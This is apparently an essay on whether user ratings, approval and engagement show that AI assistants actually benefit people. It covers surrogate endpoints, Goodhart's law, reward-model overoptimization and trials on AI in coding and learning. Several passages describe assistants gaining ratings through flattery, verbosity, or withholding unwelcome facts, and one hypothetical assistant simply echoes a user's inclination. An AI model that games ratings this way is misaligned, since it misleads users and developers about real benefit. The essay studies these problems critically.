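*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) replies that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that a person's appraisal of them can separate the good from the bad. For example, a violinist who comes to love teaching after injuring her hand can know that her preferences adapted and be glad they did. A researcher could likewise remind the user how he lost interest in his friends, then ask whether he approves of the change. This is a good answer to Elster, because the person is now aware of the process that changed his preferences. It is less convincing against Nussbaum and Sen, since people can examine a deprived life and approve of it. To detect that, a researcher also needs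 outcome measures, such as how often the user sees other people and whether he has anyone to call in a crisis.

### Approval that the influence produced

Mary approves of her health plan because she was put in it by default. In another of Sunstein's examples, a doctor advises Thomas to have a risky operation, emphasizing what he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation, emphasizing what he could lose by having it, and Thomas agrees with that too. Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Similarly, users who still believe falsehoods that an assistant validated would tend to approve of the conversations in which it validated them.

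Philosophers face the same difficulty in explaining what it is to govern oneself. If endorsing a motive makes it one's own, someone brainwashed into endorsing a motive governs himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes attempts to fix this by requiring the endorsement to have the right kind of history. It is very hard to say which histories qualify without relying on the idea of self-government that the requirement was supposed to explain.

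Sunstein replies that people's approval can rule out some influences, even when it doesn't show which of the others is better. For example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches but switches to salad after her employer rearranges the cafeteria, and she likes the salad. If she had hated it, the change would have failed the test of her approval. Where approval doesn't settle the matter, Sunstein would measure people's welfare directly or look at what informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

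Researchers studying AI can do a little better by randomly assigning users to assistants that lean in opposite directions. If both groups are equally pleased with the advice, as both versions of Mary were with their plans, their approval gives no reason to prefer either assistant. A difference in approval would be more informative, but one assistant may just be better at winning people over. It therefore helps to have users write down their goals before they first use the assistant, and later to compare the results with both those goals and their opinions at that point.

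### Choices that change what a person values

Goals written down in advance are less help when the person's values change. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes some of a person's core values. The blog post *Nudging for Changing Selves* gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a child. If someone nudges a reluctant person into adopting, and becoming a parent makes them value family life above everything else, they will be grateful for the nudge, but only because it gave them the values by which they now judge it. Pettigrew (2023) recounts in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein raised this problem together.

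*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an assistant that tries to serve a person's informed preferences must still decide what to do when those preferences change. Serving only the person's current preferences is also risky, because the system may shift them in undesirable ways. Research on self-control offers limited guidance because, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes, it mostly deals with cases like smoking, where the better course is already clear.

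Pettigrew looks for a replacement test, drawing on an account in which people facing such decisions give weight to their past, present and future values. The weights are open to dispute, but the basic idea gives researchers a usable rule. If a person approves of a change by both their old values and their new ones, their approval is strong evidence that the change benefited them. If they approve only by their new values, their approval alone doesn't settle whether it did. Few conversations with an AI assistant transform anyone, so the problem arises mainly with advice on matters such as divorce or religion, and with companionship that lasts for months.

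### Is there a rational chooser inside?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes the idea of corrected preferences. Behavioral economists have found that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria. Many of them treat this as error and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification". They argue that it presupposes a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and they see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent. The order of dishes can affect even a person who makes no mistakes, such as someone in a hurry who sensibly takes the first acceptable lunch. Removing errors wouldn't reveal what that person "really" prefers,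 because there may be no such preference.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that the idea of corrected preferences does not require an inner agent if rationality is structural, meaning that it concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. A user who wants to keep a friend but also wants to send a message she believes will end the friendship has conflicting attitudes. An observer can point out the conflict without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* goes further. It gives up purified preferences and defends a different standard for saying that people choose badly.

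Railton's theory is easier to defend than it looks, because the idealized adviser, A+, is only a device. Milk is bad for Lonnie because he is dehydrated, and this would be true even if nobody had ever imagined Lonnie-Plus. But facts rarely settle a question as clearly as they do here. When someone is deciding whether to leave a partner, the facts may support several answers equally well, which Railton allows.

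The critics have a strong case against developers who train models on their own guesses about what an ideally rational user would want, but a weaker one against researchers who ask real people for their views a month later. The woman on Thursday was a real person, though she wasn't perfectly informed or rational.

### The case for the moment

If someone laughs for an hour at stories invented by an AI character and later calls it a waste of an evening, the later judgment may be wrong. They may be ashamed of a harmless pleasure, want a researcher to think they spend their evenings on better things, or have forgotten how much fun it was.

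Frankfurt himself saw that reflection has costs. In a lecture, he called the inner division it creates a "profound threat to our well-being", because this division damages people's capacity for "untroubled spontaneity" (Frankfurt, 2005). Railton warns against assuming that unappetizing pursuits can't be part of anyone's good, since some people may need them to flourish.

A person's considered judgments can also express who they are less well than their impulses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognize herself in doing it. If she keeps the child, it would be odd to say she has failed to govern herself.

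These are good reasons to ask what a later judgment is based on. If the person learned that the advice was false or saw what it did to a friendship, the later judgment draws on information they lacked when they gave the rating. If the only change is that they are now imagining what other people would think, the rating may be the better evidence. Anonymous surveys can reduce the influence of other people's imagined opinions, and asking people to explain their regret can help identify it.

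Even if a person's later judgment is sound, it doesn't give an AI system permission to override what they want now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist a user's short-term preferences for their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

Sunstein accepts a mild paternalism about means, like that of a GPS device, which is designed on the assumption that it can find a better route than the driver can but lets the driver choose the destination. Sugden argues that this defense applies to few cases, partly because he doubts that many people would say they have a self-control problem that needs correcting. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. This result is weak support for his defense because the question began by telling respondents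 that many people believe this about themselves, and because a person who admits to eating too much hasn't asked anyone to do anything about it.

Anderson and colleagues propose that users opt in to assistants that aim at their well-being, with full transparency and the freedom to reverse the choice. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want these audited too. They also note that training on engagement can already shape how people's lives go, without anyone checking the results. A developer therefore doesn't become neutral by ignoring users' later judgments. The risk of paternalism is greatest when a company uses some people's regrets to decide what other people may have, whereas asking users a month later whether the advice helped them doesn't override anyone's choice.

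### Two verdicts on one conversation

Suppose a man is half inclined to leave a secure job and open a bakery. He describes the plan to an AI assistant, which calls it sound and brave, and he resigns. A year later the bakery is making money and he loves the work. He says the conversation was one of the best things that ever happened to him, so it passes the test of whether he approves of it after seeing the consequences.

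A researcher then shows him what the same assistant writes when a user gives identical facts but is half inclined to stay in the job. It praises the user's good sense and recommends staying. The man is still glad he opened the bakery, but he no longer approves of the advice, so the conversation fails the test of approval after learning about the influence. He had wanted an opinion on his plan, and the assistant had only repeated his own inclination.

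The second judgment is based on the same facts as the first plus one more, which doesn't make his year any worse. The first judgment may well be right about whether the conversation left him better off. But a developer deciding whether to reward the assistant for that conversation should give more weight to the second, because the next user to get the same encouragement may have a much worse plan.

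## When a rating is evidence of benefit

Developers rarely get to question a user a year later, as the researcher did with the baker. Usually they have only a thumbs-up, and how strongly it indicates benefit depends on how often users give one to conversations that did them no good.

### How much a like should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a chat helped, given that the user liked it:

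P(helped | liked) = P(liked | helped) × P(helped) / P(liked)

Suppose that 60% of chats help the user, and that users give a like to 90% of the helpful chats and 70% of the unhelpful ones. Out of 100 chats, 54 of the 60 helpful ones get a like, and so do 28 of the 40 unhelpful ones. So 54 of the 82 liked chats helped, which means a like raises the probability that a chat helped only from 60% to about 66%.

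A missing like is stronger evidence in this example. Only 6 of the 18 chats without a like helped the user, so the probability of benefit drops to 33%. But this assumes that every user rates the chat, and in practice few do.

A like becomes more informative as the two rates move apart. If users still like 90% of helpful chats, the result depends on how many unhelpful ones they like:

| Unhelpful chats that users like | Chance that a liked chat helped |
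|---|---|
| 90% | 60% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 10% | 93% |

A like can even be evidence that a chat didn't help. This happens if useful answers are often unwelcome. If 60% of chats are helpful, and users like 70% of the helpful ones and 90% of the unhelpful ones, then a chat that gets a like has only about a 54% chance of being helpful.

People like unhelpful answers for several known reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes research showing that people prefer responses that agree with them and judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Models that imitate human judgments also favor longer responses.

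Collecting more likes doesn't solve the problem. In the original example, users like 82% of all chats. That figure rises to 84% if a new version of the assistant helps in 70% of chats instead of 60%. It also rises to 84% if the new version helps no more often but gets likes on 75% of its unhelpful chats instead of 70%. A large A/B test would detect the two-point rise but wouldn't show which change caused it.

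### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers have the same problem when they can't wait years to see whether patients live longer. They often use a surrogate, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, give two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome. Blood pressure has passed this kind of scrutiny as a surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it.

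A drop in irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be very poor evidence that a drug was helping. Patients who had irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and certain drugs suppressed them, so doctors prescribed these drugs to hundreds of thousands of people a year. A trial then assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped it early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo.

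Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways it can happen, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

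- The treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction. A draft that takes the user's side more firmly pleases her more and angers her partner more.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Easygoing people may give high ratings and also have calmer relationships, whatever the assistant writes.
- The treatment improves the surrogate for some people and affects the outcome for others. An update might delight programmers whose code already worked, while giving slightly worse advice to people in distress.

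*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a graph of two straight lines to show that a measure can correlate perfectly with an outcome within each group and still rank the groups wrongly. Suppose that users of a blunt assistant gain two units of benefit for every star they give, and users of a flattering one gain one unit per star. Ratings then predict benefit perfectly within each group. But if the blunt assistant averages three stars and the flattering one four, their average benefits are six units and four, so the assistant with the higher rating does less good.

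Comparing assistants by their ratings would be safe if a given rating implied the same benefit whichever assistant received it. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the general version of this condition in 1989, but it is hard to verify without measuring the outcome. A more practical check is whether, across many past trials, the treatments that improved the surrogate measure more also improved the outcome more. Across 24 trials of one type of cancer drug, effects on tumor shrinkage and on survival had a correlation of only 0.57.

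A surrogate measure that works for one class of drug may fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but a form of hormone therapy lowered cholesterol and increased cardiac events. Similarly, evidence that ratings track benefit in programming wouldn't show that they track it in relationship advice.

Reversals seem to be uncommon in ordinary product tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve content quality. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and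 lower after two years.

These results are reassuring about predicting engagement, but they are much weaker evidence about benefit, because the long-run outcomes were business measures such as whether people kept using the product. The results also depend on nobody exploiting the short-run measure. One of the experts gave the example of a company that finds that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days, and then sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise early activity without creating the interest that used to produce it.

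### Benefit plus charm

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Some of the damage occurs even if a developer merely selects the answers people rate highly.

Let an answer's rating be R = B + C, where B is its benefit and C is its charm, meaning everything else that raises the rating. Suppose for now that benefit and charm are independent and follow bell curves. Then the average benefit of answers with a given rating lies on a straight line whose slope is Cov(B, R) / Var(R). Because B and C are independent, Cov(B, R) is just Var(B), and Var(R) is Var(B) + Var(C). This gives

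E[B | R = r] = average benefit + (r − average rating) × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(C))

When an answer scores 10 points above average, 5 of those points come from benefit, on average, if benefit and charm vary equally, and only 2 do if the variance of charm is four times that of benefit. Choosing highly rated answers helps users in both cases, but the average gain in benefit is half the gain in rating in the first case and a fifth in the second.

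The formula implies that a higher rating always means more expected benefit. This can fail if charm and benefit are not independent, for example when an answer is charming because it leaves out a warning. If charm has four times the variance of benefit and the two have a correlation of −0.6, the slope becomes slightly negative, and an answer rated 10 points above average is expected to be about 0.8 points less beneficial than average.

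The shape of the distributions matters too. If charm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers are vastly more charming than the rest, the very highest scores come almost entirely from charm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, if benefit has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average benefit of the selected answers falls back to that of all answers as the cutoff score rises. The problem is much milder with bell curves, for which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the correlation between measure and goal fades only very slowly as selection becomes stricter.

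### When a developer can raise charm directly

Developers can also make answers more charming on purpose. Suppose that a month's work can raise either the average benefit of an assistant's answers by 1 point or their average charm by 3. A team judged on ratings will choose charm. Ratings then rise by 3 points and benefit doesn't change, but anyone still using the formula with equal variances and the old averages would infer that benefit had risen by 1.5. If the extra charm comes from withholding unwelcome facts, and this lowers benefit by half a point, ratings still rise by 2.5 while benefit falls, which is the surrogate paradox.

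Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization against an imperfect score continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimized language models against the imitations. The score from the large model rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score kept improving. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the large model's score followed

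score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any that the imitation had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the imitation may keep rewarding length past the point where length helps. Independent, bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall, because it would only have slowed the rise. Larger imitations were less prone to this problem. The experiment covers the gap between a learned score and the preferences it imitates, but not the further gap between what people prefer and what benefits them.

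Nie and colleagues at Meta ran into similar trouble with real users. Their models for predicting thumbs-up or continued conversation agreed well with their main preference model when used only to compare versions of the AI characters. When used as training targets, the same models had exploitable flaws. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and gave one to the final answer instead, so the thumbs-up model scored wordy answers above questions. Like the users who left hearts, they also tended to give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, which rewarded flattery. The team kept these signals only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

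### A user with two selves

Ratings at least record an opinion. Time spent is harder to interpret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a model of someone browsing a feed. They compare the user to a guest who has finished a bowl of chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

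The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

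The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, gaining v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. If the user visits at all, the averages are

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if expected welfare is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, raising moreishness has these effects:

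| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises until the platform becomes worthless to the user, who then abruptly quits. But suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and instead raises q to 0.8 by offering content that stays interesting for longer. The user again consumes five items, and welfare rises to 5. A platform that counts items records the same increase from four to five whether welfare has risen to 5 or fallen to 3.

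The main theorem shows that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, either it is more moreish or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. Some moreishness can even leave the user better off if the more moreish content is also more valuable.

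In this model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so all the harm comes from misreading their behavior. This is a strength of the argument, but the argument also rests on other assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as real, and anyone who doubts that people have a rational chooser inside them will dispute this. They also assume that users can accurately forecast how much a visit will benefit them, that items are independent of one another, and that habits don't build up.

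The last two assumptions fit AI chat poorly because each answer depends on the conversation so far and people may grow used to asking. A chat may also be long because the problem is hard. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) brings the model closer to AI chat with the example of a psychologist chatbot. The reflective self chooses whether to talk in a given mode, the impulsive self determines how long the conversation lasts, and an algorithm learns which mode to offer by default. To steer the algorithm away from a mode that keeps them talking too long, users may have to engage with that mode less often than they otherwise would.

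Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to identify the kind of content a platform has. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform doesn't need many surveys, because it uses them to decide how far to trust its engagement data rather than optimizing the survey answers.

### Conditions that make ratings informative

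Ratings are better evidence when users give them after the consequences have arrived, as with the programmer's script but not the message to a partner. It also helps if the user can check the result. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built test cases with known correct answers and compared revisions that a model made with and without the user's feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. AI judges frequently preferred the worse revisions, so replacing users with an AI judge would have lost useful information. However, this feedback described particular faults, which gives a developer more information than a star rating.

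Expertise can substitute for checking, since an expert may recognize a bad answer that reads well, much as some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the 2025 GPT-4o update. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives a medical example of the risk of relying on preferences alone. If the people whose ratings train a system mostly favor lifestyle remedies, the system will tend to recommend diet and exercise over statins, but their preference doesn't change how well either treatment works for a particular patient.

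Finally, ratings are more trustworthy when nobody has optimized the assistant to obtain them. A company can keep a set of ratings out of training and use it only to check the finished model. This gives only partial protection, because a company that tests ten versions and launches the one with the best ratings has still selected partly for how charming the assistant is.

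## Trials comparing how helped people feel with how well they perform and learn

A company that has only user ratings can't tell how much they reflect the AI's charm. Several trials, mostly with programmers and students, have investigated this by asking people how much an AI tool helped and then measuring the result separately. People often misjudged how much AI had helped them, with errors in both directions.

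### Programmers who felt faster

The best-known example comes from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

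The researchers measured the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before the trial, the programmers' predictions implied that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but the researchers estimated that AI had increased it by 19%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, as economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

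The programmers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly because they did each task only once. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working this way took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but easier work is also a benefit, which completion times don't measure.

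The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found may no longer hold. They warned at the time that it might not apply to smaller projects, to programmers who knew their code less well, or to better AI. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, although a slowdown of up to 9% remained plausible for both groups.

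METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers now refused to join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

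This had happened to some extent in the original trial. The programmer who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. Leaving out such tasks could have made AI look less useful than it was. It does less to explain why the programmers felt faster, because METR had asked how much AI sped them up on the tasks they submitted during the study.

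The newer experiment therefore makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to later tools, but it doesn't show whether programmers have become better at judging their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they had the earlier finding in mind. The survey didn't independently measure output, so it can't show whose estimates were right.

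### Students who didn't notice what they had missed

People find it even harder to notice when they haven't learned something. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in fall 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

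During practice, the researchers let some classes use only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table gives scores out of 1, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

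| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 | About the same as the comparison group |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 | Better than the comparison group |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the comparison group in practice but 17% lower on the exam, a loss of about 0.2 SD. They didn't believe they had learned less or done worse. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but their scores were no different from the comparison group's.

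After each exam, Bastani and colleagues also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have AI help. The GPT Base group offered over two minutes more than the students who had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor group offered nearly four minutes more. These answers made some sense, because a chatbot would probably have raised their exam scores. But they reflect how much students expected the tool to help during an exam, not how much they had learned by practicing with it.

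Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer. When the researchers did the same, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. It seems that many students had copied the answers, since they would probably have repeated the faulty reasoning on the exam if they had studied it. Copying may also explain why they didn't notice a loss, since they finished practice with more correct answers than they would have alone.

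The trial covered one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were new. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they "tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

### Giving up sooner

Students who get used to quick answers might also stop trying when the answers are gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online.

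In one experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a sign of giving up.

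These figures probably exaggerate the effect, as the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and 43 of the 49 people they excluded were in the control group. People in the AI group who were bad at fractions could stay in by copying the AI's answers, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI group.

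The researchers fixed this in an experiment with 667 people, who all first took a short test without AI. The AI group later solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The AI group skipped 10% of them and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a reading experiment with 201 people, the AI group solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

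All three experiments found worse performance after AI was removed, but the evidence that people gave up sooner is less consistent. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so some of the effect may have come from suddenly losing a tool they were relying on. They also report how people performed but not how helped they felt, so we don't know whether participants would have noticed that they were doing worse.

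### A trial in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

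In the October version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher a week later. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a one-week gap at least that large about 7% of the time. In the July version, they had reported an immediate gain of 0.27 SD and estimated that about 76% of the gain in percentage points remained after a week. The October estimate is 54%, so the evidence that the gain lasts is weaker than it first seemed.

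Some of the immediate gain may have come from rule-breaking rather than learning, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test. The gain falls to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes exclude students who admitted breaking the rules, and is 0.24 SD when they exclude those whom supervisors caught. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

On a scale from 0 to 10, students with access to AI rated their knowledge of the topic about the same as the control group did, both immediately and a week later. They enjoyed the task slightly more, however, and 88% of those who used AI called it helpful. Asking only about knowledge would therefore have missed the benefit that asking about helpfulness revealed.

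Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the later test. The control group guessed that AI would have added 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9. Trying AI for 35 minutes made students' estimates much more realistic, whereas METR's programmers lowered theirs only from 24% to 20% after many hours of work.

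### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. Students learn math by solving problems, so a chatbot that supplies the answers takes away their practice, whereas a good explanation can help students understand gene editing. The delay before testing doesn't explain the disagreement, since Bastani, Liu and Contractor and their colleagues all tested people soon after they used AI.

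Most of the Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, they might have finished the essay quickly and done something else, so Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

How people used AI seems to matter too. In the experiment with 667 people, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in their chat logs. Students who had AI do the work submitted initial essays that scored 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later scored slightly below.

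That comparison rests on only about six students. It also depends on how the researchers sorted the chats, since they put 32% of AI users in this category in the July version and only 9% in the October version. In both studies, people chose how to use AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to learn. Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they assigned the two chatbots, and the one that withheld answers did no measurable harm. Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments that steered learners toward using the same tool for understanding, and learners' later scores rose in four of them.

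They also combined results from 14 other experiments that gave people AI for learning and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. Many of the tools had special teaching features, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it shows that harm is not the usual result.

### What people can judge about their own benefit

People who feel more helped sometimes also perform better. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports a small trial in which students prepared medical cases with a custom chatbot and without it. They rated their understanding higher with the chatbot (4.3 against 3.9 out of 5), and teachers gave them higher marks for the discussion that followed (14.9 against 13.7 out of 16).

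But the errors in the other trials went in different directions. The programmers thought they had sped up when they had slowed down, the GPT Base students didn't notice a loss, and the Middlebury students didn't rate their knowledge higher when they had learned more. A developer therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism. Self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring performance on a task until someone has checked their accuracy on that task.

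People can more easily say whether they enjoyed something or found it tiring than how much it helped them, because judging how much it helped requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A student who has just worked through a problem with AI, for example, has no memory of working through it alone to compare with.

Features that encourage people to think can also lower their satisfaction. In another trial, prompts that led students to reflect better also made them less satisfied with the AI's hints, while their immediate performance stayed the same. A developer who went by satisfaction would remove the prompts, and immediate scores would give no reason to keep them. Only a later test could show whether the better reflection was worth the drop in satisfaction. Making students do more of the work doesn't always make them less satisfied. The students with GPT Tutor, which refused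 to give them solutions, rated their practice sessions as more useful than the comparison group did.

### When a lost skill is not a loss

All the learning trials test people without AI, but outside a trial they may never have to give it up. Someone who always has a calculator loses little by forgetting long division. A rough calculation with the Turkish results shows how far this argument can go. GPT Base raised scores by 0.137 when students had it and lowered them by 0.054 when they didn't. If a student has the chatbot for a fraction p of future problems, and both effects stay the same, the average change in score is

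0.137p − 0.054(1 − p)

A student who could use GPT Base on more than about 28% of future problems would get a higher average score than one who had never used it.

The calculation counts every problem equally, which is often wrong. Bastani and colleagues point out that US aviation regulators advised pilots to use autopilot less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. A pilot might need that skill on very few flights, but it could matter more on those than on all the others combined. People also need some skill to check an AI's work, which the students who copied wrong answers didn't do. This objection gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

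A better objection from Liu and colleagues, which applies to students, is that some skills are needed to learn others. A person who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, and using a calculator won't give them the understanding they lack. If AI also makes people give up sooner, the harm could spread to subjects in which they never used it. But an experienced accountant who lets AI handle a routine calculation has already learned what they can from doing it, and may reasonably prefer to use the time for something else.

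The trade-off may also be avoidable. GPT Tutor raised practice scores more than GPT Base did and caused no measurable loss on the exam. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so a more accurate GPT Base might have matched its practice scores. But students who copied the answers would still have missed the practice of solving the problems themselves.

Whether a lost skill matters also depends on what the person wanted. The Turkish students gave their opinions right after each exam, before they knew their results. To find out whether, on reflection, they endorsed using the chatbot, the researchers would have had to show them their scores with and without AI and ask whether they would choose to practice that way again.

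## Trials of advice that agrees with the user

Researchers have studied advice about quarrels by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how readily they agree, then comparing people's opinions of the advice with what they intended to do next. They use this method because people who take such advice never see what would have happened otherwise. There is also no way to grade the advice as objectively as an exam measured the Turkish students' learning, regardless of what the students believed they had learned.

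### An ally or a critic

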